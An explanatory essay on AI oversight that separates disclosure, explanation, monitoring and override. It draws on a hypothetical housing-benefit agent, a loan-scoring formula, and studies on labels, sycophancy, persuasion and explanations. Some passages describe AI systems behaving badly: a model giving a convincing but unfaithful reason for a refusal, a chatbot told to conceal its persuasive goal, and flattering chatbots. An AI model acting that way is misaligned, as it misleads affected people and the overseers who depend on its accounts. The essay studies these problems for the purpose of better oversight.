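# Disclosure, explanation, monitoring and override: four separate goals of AI oversight

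## What the four goals are

AI oversight covers the ways people stay informed about AI systems and keep the power to correct them. Laws, company policies and research papers use the phrase for at least four goals. Disclosure means telling people that an AI system is in use, that AI made a piece of content, or what a system's developer has done about safety. Explanation means saying why a system produced a particular output. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour or its effects to detect problems. Override means disregarding, reversing or halting what a system does, and shutdown is its strongest form.

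People easily mix up these goals, partly because words such as "transparency" and "human control" can refer to several of them. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the assurance that there is a "human in the loop", argues that writers increasingly confuse an information or feedback loop with a control or decision process. Following one example through all four goals makes the differences easier to see.

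### A city and its housing-benefit agent

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to process its housing-benefit claims. The agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. It is called an agent because it can also act. It opens the claimant's file, reads the payslips and the lease, works out the entitlement, sends the letter and orders the payment. Before each decision, the model writes intermediate reasoning text, which researchers call its chain of thought.

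The company that developed the agent is its provider, and the city is its deployer. The clerks who work with it are users. The claimant is an affected person, meaning that the city uses the agent's output in dealing with them, even if they never use the system themselves. The overseer is an officer the city has assigned to watch the agent and step in when necessary. A regulator outside the city checks that the city and the provider follow the law.

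Public administrations are close to this arrangement. Between March and May 2026, German municipalities ran 20 pilot projects with AI software, including one for housing-benefit claims in Nettetal. According to *Deutschland kann KI*, a report on the pilots by the federal digital ministry (BMDS), the software never decided a case on its own, and in Nettetal a caseworker made the final decision on every grant. The software often made mistakes in the harder tasks. In the district of Borken, a system that checked the assets of people applying for care benefits was 60 per cent accurate at that step, against a target of more than 90 per cent.

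Austria's lower house voted on 23 September 2026 to create a legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Until then, a human had to approve each decision, a requirement that fully automated systems could not meet, according to the Österreichisches Parlament's explanatory notes to the bill. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the responsible state secretary named fee notices and general subsidies as examples of use; the upper house had yet to consent, but observers expected it to.

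### Who receives what, and when

The imagined city meets the goal of disclosure when its application form states that an AI agent decides claims. It meets the goal of explanation when a refusal letter gives the actual reason, for example that the agent calculated the household's income as 40 euros a month over the limit because it counted a one-off bonus as regular pay. It meets the goal of monitoring when city staff recalculate a sample of refusals by hand each month and find, for example, that the share of wrongful refusals has risen from 2 to 6 per cent. It meets the goal of override when the officer can reverse one of those wrongful refusals, or halt the agent for everybody until the provider has repaired it.

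| Goal | Who receives it | When it acts | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Affected people and users; also regulators and the public, where the subject is the developer's safety work | Usually before a decision or together with it | Information that a system is in use, or about how its developer has handled safety |
| Explanation | The affected person; an overseer or developer who examines the case | With the decision or after it | Information about one output |
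| Monitoring | The overseer, the deployer's management, the provider, the regulator | While the system runs, or afterwards from records | Information about behaviour, often across many cases |
| Override | The overseer; a user free to disregard an output; a provider or regulator with authority to stop the system | Before a decision takes effect, while the system runs, or after the decision | Power over the outcome |

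The last row does not include the claimant. A claimant can appeal, but that is a request for somebody else to use the power of override, and its value depends entirely on that person's authority and willingness to use it.

The goals also differ in purpose, even when the same document serves more than one of them. The agent's chain of thought could go into the refusal letter as an explanation, or to a reviewer who scans thousands of such texts for signs of trouble. As an explanation, the text has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the refusal. To be useful for monitoring, it needs high monitorability, which is the degree to which the reviewer can detect a given kind of misbehaviour from the text.

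### Four agents that each meet one goal

A city could practise disclosure alone. Each letter would state clearly that an AI system decided the claim, then give the result as one word, "refused", with no explanation. The city would keep no statistics on the system's errors, and its contract would let no official change a decision or switch the system off. Claimants would know that an AI system had made the decision but could do nothing with that knowledge.

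In the explanation-only version, the letters go out in the housing office's name and don't mention that an AI agent made the decision, but they give full and faithful reasons for it. A claimant reads that her bonus was counted as regular pay and sees that this is a mistake. She calls the office, where a clerk agrees with her but can't change the result and doesn't pass the complaint on. A thousand other claimants may have found the same mistake in their own letters without the city learning of the pattern.

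A third city has excellent statisticians, but its agent returns only "granted" or "refused", with no reasons, and claimants believe that a person decides. The statisticians recalculate a sample of claims from the original papers and compare the results with the agent's decisions, so they know within weeks that wrongful refusals are rising. They need no explanation from the agent to detect this. They report it to managers who have no contractual right to stop the agent or amend its decisions, so the wrongful refusals continue.

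Finally, suppose an officer has a working stop button and full authority to reverse any refusal. Nobody has told claimants about the AI, the agent gives no reasons, and no one checks its results. Pressing the button would stop the agent, but nothing prompts the officer to press it.

One goal entails another only if every system that meets the first also meets the second. There are twelve possible entailments among the four goals, such as from disclosure to explanation, and the four agents provide a counterexample to each. Even so, one goal often helps with another in practice.

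The override-only agent gives its overseer power without knowledge, and an override is of little use to someone who never knows when to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists causal power and sufficient knowledge as separate conditions, among others, for an effective overseer. A city that lacks the knowledge needs better checks, while one that lacks the power needs a new contract or a stop button, so calling both defects "ineffective oversight" hides which remedy the city needs.

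In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates to evaluate supervision where no better method exists. This rough measure shows how monitoring and override combine. Suppose that officers look at half of all wrongful refusals, recognise 80 per cent of these as wrong, and correct 90 per cent of those they recognise. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so 360 out of 1,000 wrongly refused claimants get their money. The product is zero in both the monitoring-only city, where remediation is zero, and the override-only city, where coverage is zero, however high the other rates are. Disclosure and explanation are not in the formula, but they can raise coverage, because a claimant who understands a refusal is better able to bring it to an officer's attention.

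The detection factor is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research that describes people using the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If the city requires an officer to approve every refusal, the officer may start to approve them on sight after a few hundred correct ones. The city would then have a human with a formal power of override but very little review. Staff who recalculate the monthly sample run the same risk if they can see the agent's answer while they work. BMDS calls for staff training against the bias as municipalities introduce such tools, but training would do little for an officer in a system that never allowed for independent judgement. Manheim and Homewood trace part of the problem to such designs, in which some organisations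 include a person only to meet a formal requirement.

### Other ways to divide the ground

Researchers have made similar distinctions before, the most careful of them for different purposes. Manheim and Homewood start from confusion in management research. Cullen and Brennan, who studied company boards in 2017, found that some definitions treated control, monitoring and oversight as the same, and they showed that boards cannot accomplish all three. For control they adopted a definition from 1981, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight, on a definition from 2000, meant watching over the activities of others without doing things directly. These definitions of control and oversight are close to override and monitoring, respectively.

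Manheim and Homewood then propose a different division for AI. They call the whole "supervision" and split it mainly by time and by level in the organisation. Control is operational and acts before or during a system's use. Oversight belongs to policy and governance, or comes after the event, or both. Override therefore falls partly under each. Shutting the agent down is control, whereas an appeal that reverses a refusal already sent is remedial oversight. To the claimant, both are ways of changing what the agent does, but the timing still matters because she may have lost the flat if a reversal takes three months. A division by time shows this better than the fourfold one does.

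The two schemes agree closely on monitoring. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection, in which software alerts a person to unusual behaviour, as preventive oversight, and they hold that all preventive oversight ultimately needs control. An alert prevents nothing until someone acts on it, which is the problem for the city that only monitors. Manheim and Homewood also treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of any oversight, and explainability and transparency as aids to the understanding that detection requires.

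Their scheme has one awkward feature, which they discuss. Management can describe a factory's quality inspector as part of the production system, in which case the system contains a control, or as an outside party who oversees it. The same goes for an officer who reads refusal letters before they go out. Whether the officer can change the result has the same answer under either description, and is usually the more useful question for a claimant or a court.

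The clearest precedent for separating information from power is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). It defines human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. Monitoring corresponds to what the overseer needs to know, and intervention to the overseer's causal influence over the system. The paper then distinguishes three layers at which both take place. In the housing office, an officer exercises real-time oversight by correcting a single refusal before it does harm, while a developer exercises systemic oversight by tracking the agent's error rate over weeks and retraining it. At the compliance layer, an official enforces legal or contractual duties. Applying this scheme to a hiring system revealed a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave responsibility to the other,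 which a plain statement that "humans oversee the system" would have concealed.

Intervention in their sense includes not only override but also raising a flag, passing a case upwards and retraining the model. Retraining may spare next year's claimants without reversing this year's wrongful refusals, so it is worth distinguishing from the power to reverse a decision. Disclosure and explanation have a lesser place in the definition, where transparency and explainability "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight but are not components of it. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight puts affected people in the "task layer", among the things that overseers watch. A city could therefore satisfy the definition without telling claimants that the agent exists.

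Researchers also disagree about whether monitoring counts as human oversight. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum contributed to both this work and the earlier 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, which states that monitoring system performance is not itself part of human oversight. The 2024 paper emphasizes influence, so someone who can only watch a risk come about does not qualify as an effective overseer. It also treats knowledge as a condition of effectiveness. The disagreement is largely about how to classify monitoring, but it has a practical consequence, because a city that hires only statisticians has begun human oversight under one definition but not the other.

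The word "transparency" causes more confusion than "oversight" or "control". *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses. The first is explanation, meaning technical methods that make a model's workings or a specific prediction understandable. The second is mediation, the choice of words, images and interfaces used to convey information to people. Cookie banners are an example, and studies suggest that most consumers do not understand such notices. The third is literacy, the audience's ability to use the information it receives. The fourth is legal, a trade-off between openness and interests such as trade secrets, personal data and the need to stop people from gaming a system.

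Of the facets, only explanation matches one of the four goals directly. Disclosure is split between mediation, which determines how a notice reads, and the legal trade-off, which determines how much a developer has to reveal. Literacy is better understood as a condition that recipients have to meet, and Larsson and colleagues warn that a policy built on it can shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users. Monitoring and override have no facet of their own. The closest is a proposal to let official bodies examine AI systems in confidence, but examining source code is different from observing what the agent does to claimants. Larsson and colleagues' question "to whom should algorithms be transparent?" applies to all four goals, because an account of the model's parameters can satisfy an auditor without explaining anything to a tenant.

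Some writers define the goals separately but then claim that one is necessary for another. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines transparency as people's ability to see a system's design logic, data sources and operation, and explainability as their ability to understand the logic of its decisions. It then concludes that "without transparency, humans cannot control AI". Taken strictly, this is false of the housing-benefit agent, because an officer who knows nothing about its design can still stop it and reassess a claim from the lease and payslips. The weaker claim, that people are bad at controlling what they do not understand, is plausible, but only evidence about how overseers perform with and without explanations can show how far it is true.

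## Disclosure: telling people that AI is involved

Disclosure is usually easy. A city can disclose that it uses AI by adding one sentence to its application form, without changing how its AI agent works. Whether the sentence protects anyone depends on what information it includes and what people can do in response.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The most familiar kind of disclosure is telling people that they are talking to an AI system. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* treat this duty separately from the marking of content.

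Content can be marked with a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" under a picture, or with a machine-readable mark. Software can detect the machine-readable mark even if viewers don't notice it, so platforms can find AI-made images and researchers can count them. The EU rules require providers to add machine-readable marks. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, audio or video, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

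Neither of these would necessarily inform the housing-benefit claimant. She never chats with the agent, and a label on her refusal letter could mean only that a clerk made the decision and used AI for the wording. She needs a case notice, which tells her that the city used AI to decide her own claim.

Developers can also publish their safety practices, such as which dangerous abilities they test for and what would make them delay a release. Some US states now require this of the largest developers. The main readers are regulators, researchers and journalists. Publishing a model's reasoning text is harder to classify because it can serve more than one of the four goals.

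### From a notice to a different outcome

A notice that AI is involved protects people only if they act on it. To do that, they have to see the notice, understand it and believe it. The information also has to matter to a choice they face, and they need an acceptable alternative.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot on a landlord's website how much notice he must give. A banner on the page identifies the chatbot as an AI system. The disclosure works because he reads it, knows that chatbots can get the law wrong, and calls a tenants' association before he signs anything.

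The claimant reads on the application form that an AI agent decides claims. She understands and believes this, and it matters to her because her income is irregular and she would rather have a caseworker look at it. But the city uses the agent for every claim, and no other office pays housing benefit, so she can avoid the agent only by giving up the money. She sends in the form as she would have without the notice, and the agent counts her one-off bonus as regular pay.

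A box on the form to request a caseworker would help her, provided that ticking it did not delay her payment by months. Larger type or clearer wording in the notice would not help. The notice might still prompt her to check the decision afterwards, but only if the letter gave reasons.

Understanding a notice can also require more than understanding its words. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on advisers with conflicts of interest, sets three conditions for disclosure to work. Recipients must be able to estimate how far the disclosed problem has affected the information they receive, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure itself must not do harm that they leave uncorrected. A claimant who knows only that AI decided her claim cannot tell whether 2 or 6 per cent of refusals are wrong, so she does not know how suspicious to be.

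### What labels do to persuasion

In recent experiments on persuasion, messages labelled as AI-written still influenced people who saw and believed the labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it. The estimated difference in persuasive effect between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

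The experiment has limits that could matter for policy. The researchers collected the data in 2024, chose issues on which few people have firm views, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. Their label described the AI as an expert, and a plainer or more sceptical label might have had more effect.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults hold live conversations with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policy positions. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its goal.

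Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the instructions. People noticed the plain label, since 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. The instructions gave participants new information by revealing that somebody was trying to change their minds.

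The label on written messages gave many people new information, so lack of novelty does not explain the result. Without a label, 39 per cent of Gallegos and colleagues' participants thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most people believed the label but apparently did not see AI authorship as a reason to discount the argument.

Telling people more does not always reduce influence, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Perceptions did not differ significantly between people who saw a basic AI notice and people who saw no label. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice, and participants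 felt just as understood and cared for. Perhaps flattery remains pleasant after a warning, whereas people who learn that a campaign is trying to influence them have an obvious reason to resist. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The important thing to disclose about a shopping assistant may be what its operator has told it to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of participants selected a sponsored product when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote such products. The share was 26.8 per cent when the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, and 22.4 per cent with traditional search placement. Most of the increase came from the instruction to promote, which a notice that the assistant is an AI would not disclose.

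Labels have a clearer effect on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, each of whom saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label had a small effect, reducing belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The AI label did not significantly change people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post.

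The contrast with written arguments makes sense because a photograph is evidence for an event only if a camera recorded that event. A viewer who learns that software made the picture therefore loses a reason to believe the claim, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it. Even for images, the effect may be weaker on a real platform, since some respondents said they missed the small label at first, although they had only one post to look at.

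Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which warnings on some items made the items without warnings seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that incomplete AI labelling could have the same effect, making a fake image that escapes detection seem more credible because other images are labelled.

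### The cost of admitting AI use

People who disclose that they have used AI often lose others' trust. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

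The trust penalty gives people a reason not to disclose their use of AI, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed that use than when people disclosed it themselves. They found a penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but did not disappear.

More detailed disclosure does not necessarily build trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, found that trust declined when readers saw a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, but not when they saw a one-line notice. Readers checked sources more often with either version, and more so with the detailed one. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

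If AI makes a professor's grades less reliable, students should trust them less, but if the grades are just as accurate, the loss of trust is unfair. Measuring trust alone cannot distinguish these cases. The increase in source-checking is more encouraging, because readers who check sources can find out whether the article is right.

### Reminding users that a companion is not human

*§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. A Washington law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 sets the same three-hour interval for adults and requires hourly notices for minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving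 AI Safety*.

These laws are based on the assumption that reminders will make users less attached or dependent. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to studies in which people knew their chatbot companion was not human and formed strong attachments anyway. Some users confide in a chatbot because they expect no judgement or gossip from it, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

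The strongest experimental evidence on companions concerns their use, not reminders. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who attributed more humanlike properties to the companion reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

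The researchers did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and people with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see it as humanlike. Supporters of reminders therefore have only limited grounds to cite this finding as a reason to make chatbots seem less human. A reminder also might not change the perception, because a user can know that a companion is software and still respond to its apparent warmth.

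Commentators disagree about when to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, whereas Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting them to emotional or intimate ones. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends frequent reminders that also cover the system's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. A trial that randomly assigned the timing and wording of reminders could test these proposals. For now, the evidence for and against reminders is largely indirect.

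Changes to how a chatbot behaves do not depend on how users react to a disclosure notice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, recommends that developers let conversations end naturally and keep chatbots from expressing jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

### When a warning makes the advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Psychologists observed this well before modern chatbots, in research on conflicts of interest. A doctor has such a conflict when she prescribes the products of a drug company that pays her, and regulators often require her to tell patients about the payment.

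*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how disclosure can go wrong. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators (Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details). Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read the advice and made a guess. Estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

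The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers who shared the estimators' interest in accuracy suggested a mean of $16.48. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice further, but by less than $2.50, too little to offset the additional $4 of exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who had received no warning.

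Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the other person has had fair warning. In strategic exaggeration, they inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the recipient. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers stood to gain if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52 per cent of choosers complied. When they disclosed it, 81 per cent did, although they trusted the advice less. Choosers felt uncomfortable refusing because it might imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow bad advice if they could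 decide in private or after a cooling-off period.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when recipients get feedback, when they can punish bad advisers, or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient can rarely prove otherwise. Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection suggests that disclosure is likely to help when people can check the advice they get. A housing benefit officer can do this by recalculating a claim from the payslips and the lease. It is much harder to check a companion chatbot's advice about a friendship.

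This research tested people who advised other people, so only part of it carries over to AI. A claimant has little reason to worry about offending software. Moral licensing seems a more plausible danger, since people still decide how carefully to run a system. City officials who have printed "AI can make mistakes" on their letters may feel less obliged to look for those mistakes.

A campaign that had to publish its chatbot's instructions could respond with strategic exaggeration, rewriting them to persuade people more forcefully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not capture this response, because they used the same chatbot in all three groups and gave it no information about which disclosure a participant had seen. The halving of persuasion they found may therefore overstate what the same rule would achieve in practice.

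### What disclosure is good for

Disclosure has purposes other than making people less persuadable or less attached, such as countering impersonation. Among Gallegos and colleagues' participants who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent correctly believed that an AI had written the message. The label prevented a false belief about the author, though it did not change how persuasive the message was. The Commission gives fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as reasons for the EU rules. A fraudster will not volunteer a label, but a legal duty to disclose lets authorities act against concealment without first proving that it changed a victim's decision.

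People may also have an interest in knowing how others treat them, even if they can't act on the knowledge. A city misleads claimants if it lets them believe a caseworker has read their papers when only an AI system has, even if every decision is correct. Loewenstein and colleagues call disclosure "inherently desirable", despite the discouraging results of their experiments, because people deserve accurate information for their decisions. They also warn against letting disclosure replace more effective measures, such as removing the conflict of interest.

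A truthful notice doesn't change the system, so the agent can still be wrong, and there may still be nobody monitoring it or able to override it. But even if no claimant changes her behaviour, the notice can reach people who have more power than she does. A journalist who learns of the agent from the application form can ask the city for the agent's error rate. A researcher can compare refusals before and after the city started using the agent, and a regulator can open an investigation.

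The prospect of such scrutiny may also influence the disclosing organisation. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on health and safety warnings, which found that any benefits were more likely to come from changes in the disclosers' behaviour than in the recipients'. A company might remove a hazard to avoid having to warn about it. Cain points out a less welcome response, rearranging one's affairs so that the duty to disclose no longer applies. If the law required a notice only for fully automated decisions, a city could avoid giving one by having a clerk formally approve each of the agent's decisions.

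Outsiders also need a way to check what they read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose can mislead because it depends on what the deployer reports, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. Similarly, a regulator can rely on a developer's account of its safety tests only if the regulator can see the test records or repeat the tests.

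## Explanation: giving the reasons for an output

A claimant who learns from a notice that an AI agent refused her claim still needs to know what to dispute. An explanation can help, but the word covers several kinds of account, some of which would be of little use to her. A loan decision simple enough to work out by hand shows how they differ.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a lender scores applications with the following formula and accepts everyone who scores at least 50:

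Score = 50 + 0.5 × monthly income in hundreds of euros − 8 × missed payments

An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, and the lender's records show two missed payments. Her score is 50 + 10 − 16 = 44, so the lender refuses her.

The lender could explain how the system works in general by publishing the formula. Researchers call this a global explanation, in contrast to a local explanation of a single output. Alam and Mueller (2021) tested both kinds with AI diagnostic systems in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*. With a formula this short, anyone who has the global explanation can work out the local ones, but nobody can do that by reading the billions of numbers inside a language model.

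A feature attribution divides one output among the inputs. The applicant's income added 10 points and her missed payments subtracted 16. These figures compare her with somebody who has no income and no missed payments. The lender could instead compare her with an applicant who earns 3,000 euros, has no missed payments and scores 65. She scores 21 points less than that person, 5 because of her lower income and 16 because of her missed payments. Both comparisons are correct, but her income counts in her favour in the first and against her in the second, so a letter that lists attributions without stating the comparison can mislead her.

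A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, a loan applicant would have scored 52 with one missed payment, or exactly 50 with two missed payments and an income of 3,200 euros. The lender's choice between these explanations affects what she does next. She may look for better-paid work if the letter mentions only income, but would check her bank statements if it mentions missed payments.

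Unlike the other accounts, a justification gives grounds for thinking the output is right. The formula treats one missed payment as equivalent to 1,600 euros of monthly income. To justify that, the lender would need evidence from past loans that people who score below 50 often fail to repay, and probably also an argument that it is fair to judge them on these two facts. The applicant can understand perfectly how she scored 44 and still reasonably think the formula is bad.

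### An error the applicant can find, and one she can't

The applicant reads in her letter that the lender counted two missed payments. She remembers missing only one, and her bank statements show that she made the other on time. She sends in a statement, the lender corrects the record, and her score rises to 52.

This worked because the letter named the input and gave the value the lender had used, and she could check that value herself. If the letter had mentioned only her "credit history", she would have had to guess which entry to look at. It also worked because the lender was willing to reconsider.

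Now suppose the formula refuses one group too often. Out of 1,000 seasonal workers and 1,000 permanent employees who would all repay a loan, it refuses 300 of the seasonal workers and 100 of the permanent employees. Seasonal workers often miss a payment in winter and catch up in spring, so a missed payment is a weaker sign of trouble for them.

Each of the 300 receives an accurate letter. A seasonal worker who checks her income and missed payments finds that both are correct. The fault is that the weight of 8 is too heavy for people in her situation, and this becomes visible only when somebody compares the two groups. Publishing the formula would not expose the fault either, because the formula does not include seasonal work or show how many seasonal workers miss payments but still repay. Someone would have to collect results for many applicants, which is a task for monitoring.

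### Faithful and convincing explanations

The explanations so far have all been faithful to the formula, and an auditor can easily test this. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, the auditor can change the number from two to one, keep everything else the same and see whether the result changes.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model that reads the application and writes its own reasons. It refuses the applicant and gives low income as the reason. An auditor resubmits the application with double the income, and the model refuses it again. The model accepts it only when the auditor changes the applicant's postcode. The explanation was convincing but unfaithful, and an applicant who believed it might spend a year looking for a better-paid job and then be refused again.

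The problem of explanations not reflecting a model's computation is older than language models. In medical imaging, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a scan that the model's output is most sensitive to. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, cite earlier research in which many saliency methods produced explanations that did not depend on the underlying model. Language models explain their outputs in fluent text, and a separate research field now studies how far their reasoning text reflects their computation.

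Even a faithful explanation may do little to help people judge whether an output is right. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) distinguishes simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model would do with different inputs, from verifiability, which is whether it helps them judge if a particular answer is correct. The loan formula is fully simulatable, since anyone with a calculator can predict its output, but it gives an official no way to tell whether this applicant would repay. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation may be persuasive yet provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

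### Early experiments on catching errors

Most experiments from before 2025 gave little support to the idea that explanations improve oversight. Many people expect them to help because an overseer who sees the reasons for an output should notice when those reasons are bad.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on the effects of showing people how a model works. In them, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's predictions and its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions. People who saw a simple version of the model with its coefficients were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have made their estimates more accurate.

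The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the number that caused it was on their screens. The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A housing office could copy both measures by flagging unusual claims and having officers work out an entitlement before they see the agent's answer.

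Professionals did not do much better. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation. The researchers presented the recommendations as coming from a machine-learning model, but had simulated them and made one in three a poor choice.

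Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnostic codes. Clinicians scored 1 for a drug that experts considered a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a worst choice. Without advice, they averaged 0.357.

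| Explanation | Mean score with correct advice | Mean score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, cites this experiment with 220 clinicians in its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance uses it as an example of one of several flawed assumptions, the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. It suggests that simple explanations may encourage people to rely too much on wrong advice.

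The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explanations protect clinicians from bad recommendations, but only weak evidence that one type of explanation made matters worse. The fall from 0.357 with no advice to 0.262 with explained wrong advice was statistically significant. However, much of that fall also occurred when wrong advice had no explanation (0.298), and the confidence intervals for wrong advice with and without an explanation overlap widely.

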